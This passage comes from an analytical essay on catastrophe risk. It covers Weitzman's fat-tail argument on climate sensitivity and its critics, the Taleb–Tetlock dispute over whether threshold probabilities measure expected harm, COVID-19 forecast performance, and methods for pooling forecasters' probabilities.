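Weitzman then allowed for warming that releases further greenhouse gases, for example from thawing permafrost. Sensitivity can be written as 1.2/(1 − f), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and f is their total strength. He added 0.067 to f, based on a study of ice cores. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C, near the best estimate, only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C, because f is then close to 1. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and described them as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

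The same formula can produce a fat tail without Weitzman's statistical argument. If uncertainty about f follows a bell curve, as the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker proposed in 2007, sensitivity has a power-law tail. According to Millner, its density falls as the inverse square of the temperature, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.

Later assessments have narrowed the range. Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates, and put the 95th percentile at 4.7°C, or at most 5.7°C under alternative assumptions. The IPCC's sixth assessment report, in 2021, kept the best estimate of 3°C and gave a very likely (90%) range of 2°C to 5°C. If the temperature with a 5% chance of being exceeded is 5°C instead of 7°C, Weitzman's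 adjustment for released gases raises it to about 7°C instead of 11.5°C. His tail probabilities therefore now look much too high. But a 90% range does not show how quickly the probability falls above its upper end.

### Is the tail as fat as Weitzman assumed?

Nordhaus (2010) criticised these probabilities in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, well before the newer assessments, and objected to averaging percentiles across studies. Suppose 10 observations put an upper limit of 0.70 on some quantity, and another 10,000 put it at 0.02. The average of the limits is 0.36, but all the data together give 0.02. Weitzman acknowledged that the studies varied in reliability and that his method was simplistic. He also noted a bias in the other direction, because some of the published curves had been cut off at 10°C.

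Nordhaus also proposes an upper limit on climate sensitivity. In Antarctic ice cores, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates the first effect. Nordhaus therefore uses the sensitivity it implies as a ceiling, and suggests cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

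Weitzman answers that a limit on temperature does not limit the loss of welfare. Nobody knows how much damage 10°C or 12°C of warming would do, so the distribution of consumption can still extend almost to zero. Millner replies similarly to the argument that warming by any given date is limited. In simple models it has a maximum even if climate sensitivity has none, because the planet takes longer to reach its final temperature when sensitivity is higher. But that maximum rises with time. If consumption reaches zero at some temperature, as it surely does below the boiling point of human blood, there will eventually be some small chance of reaching that temperature. With the usual utility function and η of at least 1, any such chance makes the expected loss infinite.

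Nordhaus therefore also looks at consumption, using output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. About 11% of country-years fell within ten-year periods in which output dropped by at least 15%, and 1.1% within periods in which it dropped by more than half. The tail exponent for all these disasters is about 4.2. Nordhaus says that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, a level he considers higher than people normally show.

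This evidence is weaker than he suggests. He defines the exponent using the survival function, so the threshold equals the exponent and is 3, not 4. For drops of more than 70%, he estimates an exponent of only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that he says is too small. A threshold of 2.4 is well inside Pindyck's usual range for η. The most extreme drops also all come from one country, Liberia, and a national collapse in a functioning world economy may be weak evidence about a global one.

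Both critics also question how Weitzman's forecaster learns. Nordhaus points out that most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics, not from repeated sampling, and that a different starting curve or a firm upper limit would give a different tail. Millner sees no good reason to treat climate sensitivity as the scale s of the distribution of consumption. He adds that another common rule for expressing ignorance gives s an exponential prior, which he says would leave a thin tail.

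Expected marginal utility is still infinite under an exponential prior on s, even though that prior removes the power law. For a bell curve with known s, expected marginal utility grows as e^(η²s²/2), which is faster than the exponential prior's weight on s declines. The average over s is finite only if the weight on large values falls fast enough to offset this growth, or is zero. The infinity therefore depends less on the form of the prior than Millner suggests, and more on whether the forecaster can rule out very large values of s.

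### Is any loss infinitely bad?

The assumption about utility is easier to attack. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. People do not spend vast sums to avoid such tiny risks of their own deaths, and few would think that they should.

Pindyck shows how much changes when marginal utility has a maximum. He compares two distributions of warming over this century, each with a chance of about 10% of exceeding 4.5°C. One is exponential, with a thin tail. The other is a Pareto with a tail exponent of 4/3, and gives a 4.1% chance of more than 10°C, compared with 0.7% for the exponential. He assumes that consumption is 1/(1 + T) of its normal level after T degrees of warming, which means a loss of 91% at 10°C, and sets η at 2. Marginal utility then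 rises with temperature up to some limit and stays constant beyond it. His formulas give these values for expected marginal utility, which is 1 if there is no warming:

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

If marginal utility stops rising at some level of warming below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one. This is because the thin-tailed distribution gives more probability to warming of 2°C or 3°C, and the most extreme temperatures no longer count for more than less extreme but still terrible ones. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much society should spend.

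How often the reversal happens depends on how the two curves are matched. Pindyck's agree only at 4.5°C, and his Pareto has a median warming of 0.7°C, half that of the exponential. If a normal and a Pareto curve agree at 4.5°C and are also identical up to a shared median of 3°C, the thin tail gives the larger answer only when marginal utility stops rising at a warming below about 6°C. Under the fat tail, the answer in the table keeps increasing with the assumed limit, which supports one of Weitzman's points.

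Weitzman replies to such proposals that any bound is arbitrary and that the answer will depend on it. Millner disagrees. He suggests a smooth utility function whose marginal utility is proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η), which stays finite when consumption C is zero if ν is above zero. Using an extremely fat-tailed distribution of consumption growth and η = 4, he finds that raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price society would pay for a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the choice of ν makes little difference, and he regards such values as reasonable.

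But with ν = 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth only about 2.4 times as much to someone who has nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. That seems far too low. With ν = 0.1 the ratio is about 150, which is easier to believe, but the answer still varies greatly with ν around that value.

Millner also cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that if utility has a lower and an upper bound, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. But how improbable they must be depends on the bounds. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as an ordinary loss, a one-in-a-million chance of it can still change the ranking. The theorem rules out Weitzman's infinite result, but it does not justify ignoring a 1% chance of disaster.

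Even if each person's utility is bounded, society's total utility may not be. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but attitudes to risk vary widely. When he adds up the utilities, the total falls to minus infinity while consumption is still above zero, because a very small group of people is extremely risk-averse.

Weitzman's formula also leaves out population, even though consumption close to zero would mean that most people had died. In effect, it judges an outcome by the average welfare of whoever is alive. Millner prefers a rule called critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each living person's welfare and adds up the results. Under this rule, the survivors' misery counts for little if there are few of them. If population shrinks fast enough as consumption falls, the expected loss is finite even with the usual utility function.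 The harm of extinction is then the loss of all the worthwhile lives that people would otherwise have had, which is very large but finite.

### Policy and learning

As Nordhaus points out, the theorem does not include any policy. It gives the value of the first tiny unit of consumption that society could guarantee to the future. Other critics, including the economist Larry Karp, showed that this value can be infinite without requiring an extreme sacrifice. Once society has guaranteed the future any fixed amount, future consumption cannot fall to zero, so a further unit has finite value and the best total transfer is less than everything society has.

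Millner replies that no one can make such a guarantee about the climate. Cutting emissions changes the probabilities of different temperatures, but may leave some chance of the worst ones. In his version, consumption at high temperatures falls as T^(−γ), so the loss of utility grows as T^(γ(η−1)). The expected loss is finite only if

γ(η − 1) < the tail exponent of temperature.

Nordhaus's climate model has γ = 2. With a tail exponent of 1, as in Roe and Baker's model, the condition fails for any η of 1.5 or more. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman later proposed, where γ is about 6.7, it fails once η reaches about 1.15. When the condition fails and emission cuts do not make the tail thinner, the expected loss is infinite under every policy, so the calculation cannot rank policies. This argument is a good reply to Karp, but it still depends on unbounded utility.

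The model also has only two periods, so it leaves out learning and changes of course. If the planet warmed faster than expected, people would see this over two centuries and could cut emissions further or adapt. Weitzman raises this objection himself and replies that the climate responds to greenhouse gases with delays of up to several centuries, so a warning may come after much of the warming has become unavoidable. He also concedes that heavy spending on clean energy could turn out to be unnecessary and would be hard to reverse. He recommends research into geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere, as an emergency measure to thin the tail quickly. If such a measure worked, the distribution of outcomes would be much less dangerous than in his model.

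Pindyck adds that climate change is not the only potential catastrophe. If there were twelve, and society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one considered alone, the payments would total 120% of income. Weitzman accepts that his theorem may apply to perhaps half a dozen other risks, but thinks climate change stands out because there is so little evidence to limit estimates of how bad it could get. For large asteroids, by contrast, data on orbits and past collisions give fairly reliable probabilities.

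### Sensitivity without the infinity

Weitzman answered his critics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He writes that he cares more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used to express them, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Most of his argument now relies on examples that don't involve infinity.

One paper compares a normal and a Pareto curve for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 6°C is 2% under the normal curve and 6% under the Pareto. The chance of more than 10°C is less than one in a million under the normal curve and 1.4% under the Pareto. Most of the evidence is about the middle of the distribution, and it would hardly distinguish between the two curves.

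The other main example is the damage function, which converts temperature into economic loss. Nordhaus's model uses the formula aT²/(1 + aT²) with a = 0.002388, which gives a loss of 19% of output at 10°C. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave it at 44 times today's level instead of 55, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. Weitzman notes that Nordhaus designed the formula only for low temperatures, and concedes that with damage this mild, a fat tail in temperature hardly matters.

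In his 2009 paper, Weitzman preferred a formula in which the remaining share of output is e^(−aT²). With the same value of a, this formula and Nordhaus's agree closely at 3°C, and at 10°C the loss is still similar, at 19% under Nordhaus's formula and 21% under Weitzman's. But with η = 2 and Weitzman's Pareto curve, which has a tail exponent of about 3, the expected loss of utility is finite under Nordhaus's formula and infinite under Weitzman's. No observation of the present climate or economy could show which formula is right at 20°C or 30°C.

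Extreme outcomes also matter a great deal in more detailed models. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into a model of climate and the economy, and found that welfare estimates depend strongly on the tails. But the model's discount rate for future welfare could still matter, whereas Weitzman had suggested that the debate over discounting may be secondary. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes at least half of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, which the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely".

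Nordhaus distinguishes the strong tail dominance of the dismal theorem from the weak tail dominance in these findings. Suppose engineers are deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings, and they consider earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. Under strong tail dominance, the right distance keeps growing as they include rarer earthquakes, so there is no best policy. Under weak tail dominance, the distance eventually levels off, but only after they include very rare earthquakes. Nordhaus finds no convincing evidence of strong dominance in climate change, and the case for it depends on treating some losses as infinitely bad. Weak dominance requires only that the worst outcomes are very harmful and not too improbable. Pindyck also considers the possibility of an extreme outcome central to climate policy.

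A finite estimate can still be misleading if the assumptions behind it are not stated. Weitzman advises economists to state openly how their estimates depend on the damage assumed at high temperatures, the fatness of the tail and where they cut it off. The same advice applies whenever forecasters of catastrophe estimate a spread from limited data and then treat that estimate as known.

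## Why the chance of passing a threshold does not measure expected harm

Forecasters often estimate probabilities for yes-or-no questions about catastrophe, such as whether a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people in the next decade. This is called an exceedance probability. It counts a pandemic that kills 11 million people the same as one that kills 3 billion, so it doesn't measure expected harm. Nassim Taleb, a statistician and former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, wrote about this difference together in 2013 but have since fallen out over how much it matters.

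### The formula

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the expected harm above a threshold K. This is the part of the mean that comes from losses larger than K, with every smaller loss counted as zero. If S(x) is the survival function,

expected harm above K = K × S(K) + ∫ S(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The mean loss is the area under the survival function S, which weights each unit of loss by the probability that the loss reaches it. If only losses above K are counted, each of the first K units has weight S(K), because every such loss includes all of them. Together, these units contribute K × S(K). The units beyond K keep their original weights and contribute the integral of S from K to infinity.

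The first term is the probability multiplied by the threshold. It equals the expected harm only if no loss ever goes beyond K. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, S(x) is S(K) × (K/x)^α at every x above K. If α is above 1, the integral comes to K × S(K)/(α − 1), and the total is

α/(α − 1) × K × S(K).

The expected harm from events above the threshold is therefore 2 times "probability times threshold" when α is 2, and 11 times when α is 1.1, however high the threshold. For a bell curve, Taleb (2019) calculates in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that the factor is 1.36 at a threshold with a 10% chance of being exceeded, and 1.06 at one with a chance of one in 10,000. Someone used to thin tails could reasonably treat the two quantities as interchangeable.

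When α is 1 or less, the factor is infinite unless losses have a ceiling. Suppose α is 1, the threshold is 10 million deaths, the ceiling is 8 billion, and forecasters put the chance of passing the threshold at 5%. Probability times threshold is 500,000 deaths. The integral from 10 million to 8 billion adds 500,000 × ln(800), or 3.3 million, for a total of 3.8 million. The factor is 1 + ln(800), about 7.7.

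This calculation counts any outcome that would have passed the ceiling as exactly 8 billion deaths, so one in 800 of the pandemics above the threshold kills everyone. If the curve instead excludes those outcomes, the factor is 6.7. The exponent makes a much larger difference:

| Tail exponent α | Factor with no ceiling | Factor with a ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
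| 1.1 | 11 | 5.9 |
| 1 | Infinite | 7.7 |
| 0.62 | Infinite | 32 |

The last row uses Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics. Two forecasters who agree on the 5% could therefore expect anywhere from 1 million to 16 million deaths, depending on the exponent each assumes. Whatever the exponent, a 5% chance of more than 10 million deaths means at least 500,000 expected deaths, because the integral cannot be negative.

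### When the probability falls and the harm rises

A change in the distribution can lower the chance of passing a threshold while raising the expected harm from losses above it. Taleb uses a lognormal distribution with a fixed mean and varies σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the mean is 1, raising σ from 1 to 4 cuts the chance of a loss above 1 from 31% to 2.3%, but increases the contribution of such losses to the mean from 0.69 to 0.98. A government that tracked only the probability would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen by more than 90%.

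Taleb's example of a costly mistake about size is Morgan Stanley in 2007. The bank expected the property market to collapse and took positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one. It was right that a decline was coming, but "collapse" covered declines much worse than those it had planned for.

Psychologists have found that people overestimate the frequency of rare dangers such as botulism, floods and tornadoes, and some researchers have concluded that people worry too much about rare risks. Taleb uses the same distinction to reply that people may not separate how often something happens from how bad it is, and that someone can overestimate a probability and still underestimate the expected loss. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show that people judge expected loss accurately.

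### From a small error in probability to a large error in loss

Banks often start with a probability and find the loss that has, say, a 1% chance of being exceeded, which they call the value at risk. On a Pareto curve, the loss with an exceedance probability of p is proportional to p^(−1/α). Moving from a 1% chance to a 0.1% chance therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(1/α), which is 8 when α is 1.1 and 41 when α is 0.62. On a bell curve, the same change moves the loss only from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

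The Brier score, the most common measure of forecasting accuracy, changes very little with such an error. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The second score is less than 1% worse, even though the error could make the corresponding loss wrong by a factor of 8 or 41.

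Taleb and colleagues go further in their 2023 paper and claim that a small error in the probability can become an infinite error in the loss. They model uncertainty about the probability with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, whose parameter a controls how much weight lies near 0. The expected value of the corresponding loss is infinite if the tail exponent α is 1/a or less. When every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a is 1, so this expected value is infinite for any α up to 1.

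But treating every probability as equally likely assumes complete ignorance, which is more than a small error. If a is 2, which puts less weight near 0, the expected loss is finite for any α above 0.5, including the estimate for epidemics. The expected loss is also finite whenever losses have a ceiling. The result matters less for tournament questions, which fix the threshold in advance. If the threshold is 10 million deaths and the shape of the tail above it is known, a probability that is 20% too high makes the expected harm 20% too high. The bigger problem is that answers to these questions contain no information about the tail's shape.

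### Taleb and Tetlock's joint paper

*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binary" from "vanilla" exposures, terms taken from options trading. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price passes some level, whereas a vanilla, or ordinary, option pays more the further the price goes. Taleb and Tetlock argued that most real exposures are vanilla, that decision-makers often confuse them with binaries, and that using binary bets to protect against vanilla losses can be disastrous. For example, they point out that a few observers in the early twentieth century foresaw a war among Europe's great powers, but almost none expected it to kill 20 million people and prepare the way for another that killed 60 million.

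### The argument over COVID-19 forecasts

The dispute became public in 2020, through an exchange that at first had little to do with Tetlock. The *International Journal of Forecasting* invited Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis to develop their opposing views on COVID-19 and respond to each other, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

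In March 2020, Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, blamed the failures of epidemic models on poor data, wrong assumptions, extreme sensitivity to those assumptions, groupthink and other faults. They recommended forecasting whole distributions instead of single numbers. They also argued that anyone who considers extreme outcomes should consider them for every kind of harm, including the harm lockdowns might do to health, the economy and society.

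Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single number describes a fat-tailed quantity poorly even if it happens to come true. One reason is that epidemics grow exponentially, so modest errors in the growth rate become huge errors in the toll. If the natural logarithm of the toll is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below a central forecast, the expected toll is 3.8 times the central one. If the total growth follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the toll follows a power law.

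Ioannidis and two other colleagues had calculated that, in 17 of 24 badly affected places, people under 65 had about the same average daily risk of dying from COVID-19 as from driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues also rejected this comparison, because car accidents are not contagious. If a thousand more people than usual died, an epidemic would be a far more likely cause than a thousand extra crashes. This is a strong reply, because a low average risk for one person does not limit total deaths when deaths depend on each other.

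Ioannidis and colleagues also objected to the list of 72 epidemics from which Cirillo and Taleb had estimated the tail. They said it suffered from selection bias because it omitted the tens of millions of outbreaks with only a couple of deaths that must have occurred. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is meant for only the largest events, and that the exponent stayed similar in nine random samples of 30 epidemics from the list.

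Both sides were partly right. Leaving out small outbreaks does not bias the exponent above a high threshold. But small outbreaks are needed to estimate S(K), the chance that a new outbreak will pass the threshold. A decision-maker in January 2020 needed both numbers, and a list that begins at 1,000 deaths cannot show how likely an outbreak with a handful of cases is to reach that size.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do under uncertainty. Taleb and colleagues argued that unreliable data strengthen the case for precaution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane. The analogy works because a passenger loses little by leaving before take-off, whereas Ioannidis was concerned that lockdowns did substantial harm. The two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggests, since Taleb and colleagues preferred border controls, masks and limits on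 superspreading events, and described lockdowns as the result of failing to take such measures early.

COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. This shows that the early concern was justified. But as Taleb's own argument implies, we cannot infer the distribution of possible tolls from a single one.

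### The attack on superforecasting

In the same paper, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They wrote that using tournaments to build survival functions for tails "is simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory", and called survival functions "essentially useless for risk management purposes". They thought tournament organisers chose yes-or-no questions because the answers are easy to forecast and score. Taleb (2020) had noted in his opening statement for the exchange that insurers and financiers use expected shortfall instead of survival functions.

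Taken literally, the claim about survival functions conflicts with the formula Taleb published three years later, which calculates expected harm from the survival function alone. A narrower version is correct, because one point on the curve is not enough to calculate expected harm, and a curve drawn only from observed frequencies stops at the largest event on record.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that superforecasting was never meant to measure tails. US intelligence agencies sponsored the original tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with classified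 information.

They compared Taleb's criticism to dismissing a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because patients still cannot see predators miles away. But they conceded that their methods probably help less as events become rarer. No one had tested how well superforecasters handled tail risks.

### Tetlock's signal-detection example

Tetlock and colleagues argued that the two research programmes complement each other, and used signal detection theory to show how. The hit rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A forecaster who sounds the alarm more readily raises both rates. Greater skill means fewer false alarms at the same hit rate.

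They drew hypothetical curves for two levels of skill, roughly matched to superforecasters and ordinary forecasters in the tournaments:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this account, Tetlock's programme tries to move forecasters to the better curve, while Taleb urges decision-makers to move further along whichever curve they are on, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer disasters.

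If 10 of 1,000 worrying situations will end in catastrophe, superforecasters with a hit rate of 84% would catch about 8 of the 10 and raise 495 false alarms. Other forecasters would raise 663 at the same hit rate. If a response always works, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when the harm from a catastrophe is at least 60 times the cost of a response, or 80 times with the less skilled forecasters. The extra skill is valuable, but the harm can vary by a factor of hundreds between a catastrophe just above the threshold and the worst case, and the curves don't reflect that. The curves also assume a level of skill measured on events with chances of 10% to 90%, which may not carry over to events with a chance of 1%.

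Tetlock and colleagues' other main argument is that every precautionary alarm rests on an unstated judgment of probability. Taleb and colleagues had accepted that some claims of risk are frivolous and limited their precautionary rule to systemic risks from fat-tailed processes in which harm multiplies. Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could identify the frivolous claims without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, they argued, any group with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

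This argument is sound, but it requires less forecasting skill than Tetlock's programme offers. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, the decision-maker needs to judge only whether the chance of that harm is above 0.1%, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. Whether the probability is 2% or 4% matters less when the precaution is cheaper and the possible harm is larger.

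### The 2023 reply

Taleb and colleagues responded with the threshold formula and the result about infinite errors. Because losses can have a fat tail and probabilities cannot, they concluded that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected harm. They also rejected Tetlock's claim that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary. They read the paper as arguing the opposite for fat-tailed quantities, and Taleb gave this as his reason for refusing to take part in the intelligence agencies' tournament.

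In their formula, the probability of passing a threshold sets a minimum for the expected harm, and for a tail of known shape the expected harm is proportional to that probability. This contradicts the claim that the probability provides no information. But the mathematics does establish that no one can calculate the expected harm from one such probability alone, however accurate it is. Tetlock and colleagues did not dispute this, and said that measuring tails would need different questions and scoring rules.

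The remaining dispute is mostly practical. Taleb and colleagues asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the first change raises expected harm by 13% and the second raises it tenfold. Each side chose an example that suits its case, and neither offered evidence about how often forecasting tournaments produce a change as large as the second.

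Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to be open about the returns of his strategies for hedging against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that qualified investors could already see those returns and that one track record proves nothing, and they asked why superforecasters were not rich.

### Do several thresholds or a full distribution solve the problem?

Asking about several thresholds recovers much of the missing information. In the earlier example, if we know only that the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 5%, the expected deaths from pandemics above that threshold could be anywhere from 500,000 to 400 million. They would be 400 million if every such pandemic killed all 8 billion people. Suppose forecasters also put the chance of more than 100 million deaths at 0.5% and of more than 1 billion at 0.05%. Because the survival function never rises as losses grow,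 these answers narrow the range to between 1.4 million and 13 million. A straight line through the three points on logarithmic scales, extended to the ceiling of 8 billion, gives the correct figure of 3.8 million.

Death tolls have an upper limit, and a handful of yes-or-no bets at well-spaced thresholds can usefully approximate the loss. Taleb objects that it would take an infinite series of such bets to reproduce an open-ended loss, which is true if the reproduction must be exact.

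The harder problem is judging whether forecasts at the highest thresholds are accurate. If the chance of more than a billion deaths is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, and the tail above a billion has the same shape, the expected death toll in the example rises by more than a quarter. Any plausible number of past questions would be too few to test whether a forecaster can tell those two probabilities apart.

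Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for continuous distributions and using logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Logarithmic scoring penalizes errors in small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecast of 0.1% makes the expected logarithmic score 25% worse, but the expected Brier score less than 1% worse. However, among 100 independent events of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none occurs, in which case a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better under either rule than one who said 1%.

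Forecasters asked for a range may still give one that is too narrow, as happened with COVID-19. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts in April 2020, asking for best estimates for the end of the year and for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the true figures. The experts did better than 2,086 members of the public but still substantially underestimated the pandemic's size.

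Professional modelling teams had similar trouble forecasting over much shorter periods. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. During the growth phases of three large waves, when a warning would have been most useful, intervals that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

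Even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval is not enough to calculate expected harm. It normally leaves a 2.5% chance of a result above its upper end, and it does not show how far above that end the result could be. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the worst 2.5% of outcomes account for 72% of the expected harm.

In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are nearly useless, but added that forecasting distributions is very hard. Taleb and colleagues replied that the situation is worse than that, because a distribution built from observed frequencies misses the tail. They recommend using extreme value theory to estimate the tail exponent, which they say becomes clear fairly quickly.

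For epidemics, the tail exponent α is still too uncertain for this method to give a single estimate of expected harm, so forecasters who use it have to report a range. Cirillo and Taleb's one-standard-error range for α runs from 0.47 to 0.91. With a threshold of 10 million deaths and a ceiling of 8 billion, expected harm is 64 times the product of the threshold and the probability of passing it if α is 0.47, and 10 times that product if α is 0.91.

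A more direct approach is to ask forecasters for the average toll if the highest threshold is passed. Multiplying that average by the probability of passing the threshold gives the expected harm from events above it, without assuming a power law. In the example, pandemics that kill more than a billion people kill 3.1 billion on average. This average must lie between the threshold of 1 billion and the ceiling of 8 billion, so an estimate within that range can be wrong by at most a factor of eight. The error in the probability of passing a billion deaths has no such limit, and that probability is the number tournaments are least able to check.

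## Combining several people's probabilities for one event

When a type of disaster is too rare for anyone to check a probability against past cases, organisations often ask several forecasters and combine their answers. The rule for combining them hardly matters if the answers are close together, but if they range over several orders of magnitude, two reasonable rules can give probabilities that differ tenfold, which makes the expected harm differ tenfold as well.

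### Seven forecasts of a nuclear strike on London

On 3 October 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published seven people's probabilities that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. From lowest to highest, they were 0.000001%, 0.0144%, 0.056%, 0.1%, 0.12%, 0.1251% and 1%. The highest is a million times the lowest. If the lowest probability applied every month, London would be hit about once every 8 million years on average.

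These are the usual ways to pool n probabilities, p₁ to pₙ:

- **Arithmetic mean:** (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- **Median:** the middle probability, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- **Trimmed mean:** the mean after dropping the same number of forecasts from each end.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** turn each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together and take the nth root. The pooled probability is then o/(1 + o). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

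For small probabilities, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the last rule is close to a geometric mean of the probabilities. Converting to odds matters for larger probabilities. If two forecasters say 1% and 99%, the geometric means of their probabilities are 9.9% that the event happens and 9.9% that it doesn't. Jaime Sevilla notes in *Aggregating forecasts* that rescaling these two figures to add up to 100% gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds, here 50%.

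The rules give very different results for London:

| Rule | All seven forecasts | Without the highest | Without the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.202% | 0.069% | 0.236% |
| Median | 0.100% | 0.078% | 0.110% |
| Arithmetic mean, one dropped from each end | 0.083% | 0.073% | 0.100% |
| Geometric mean, one dropped from each end | 0.066% | 0.056% | 0.096% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.020% | 0.010% | 0.103% |

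Samotsvety published an estimate of 0.066%, the geometric mean of its forecasts with the highest and lowest removed. The next day, the group corrected an aggregation error and warned that its estimates were sensitive to each forecast because it had so few. The single forecast of 1% accounts for 71% of the arithmetic mean. Removing the forecast of one in 100 million would make the geometric mean of odds five times as high.

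The choice of mean could affect a decision about whether to stay in London. A person with 50 years left to live has about 440,000 hours. If a strike on London meant certain death, the expected loss from staying for the month would be 87 hours under the geometric mean of odds and 890 under the arithmetic mean, which is more hours than there are in a month. Samotsvety's earlier forecast, from March 2022, used a different panel of eight, and its pooled estimate implied a loss of about 10 hours. The individual forecasts in that panel implied losses from less than a minute to about two days.

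The October forecasters also estimated the probability of each step that could lead to a strike. Their pooled figures were 5.3% for Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month, 2.5% for the conflict then spreading within another month, and 14% for a strike on London within a month after that. Multiplying these gives 0.019%. The result should have been higher than the direct estimate of 0.066%, because it allows more time for escalation. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, thought a threefold discrepancy was fairly normal for events with a chance below 1%, and gave more weight to the lower figure. Multiplying the arithmetic means for the three steps would instead give 0.21%.

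### When the arithmetic mean is right

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one forecaster is right and each is equally likely to be that one, as in the earlier example of nine analysts. This follows from the law of total probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 10% and 1%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

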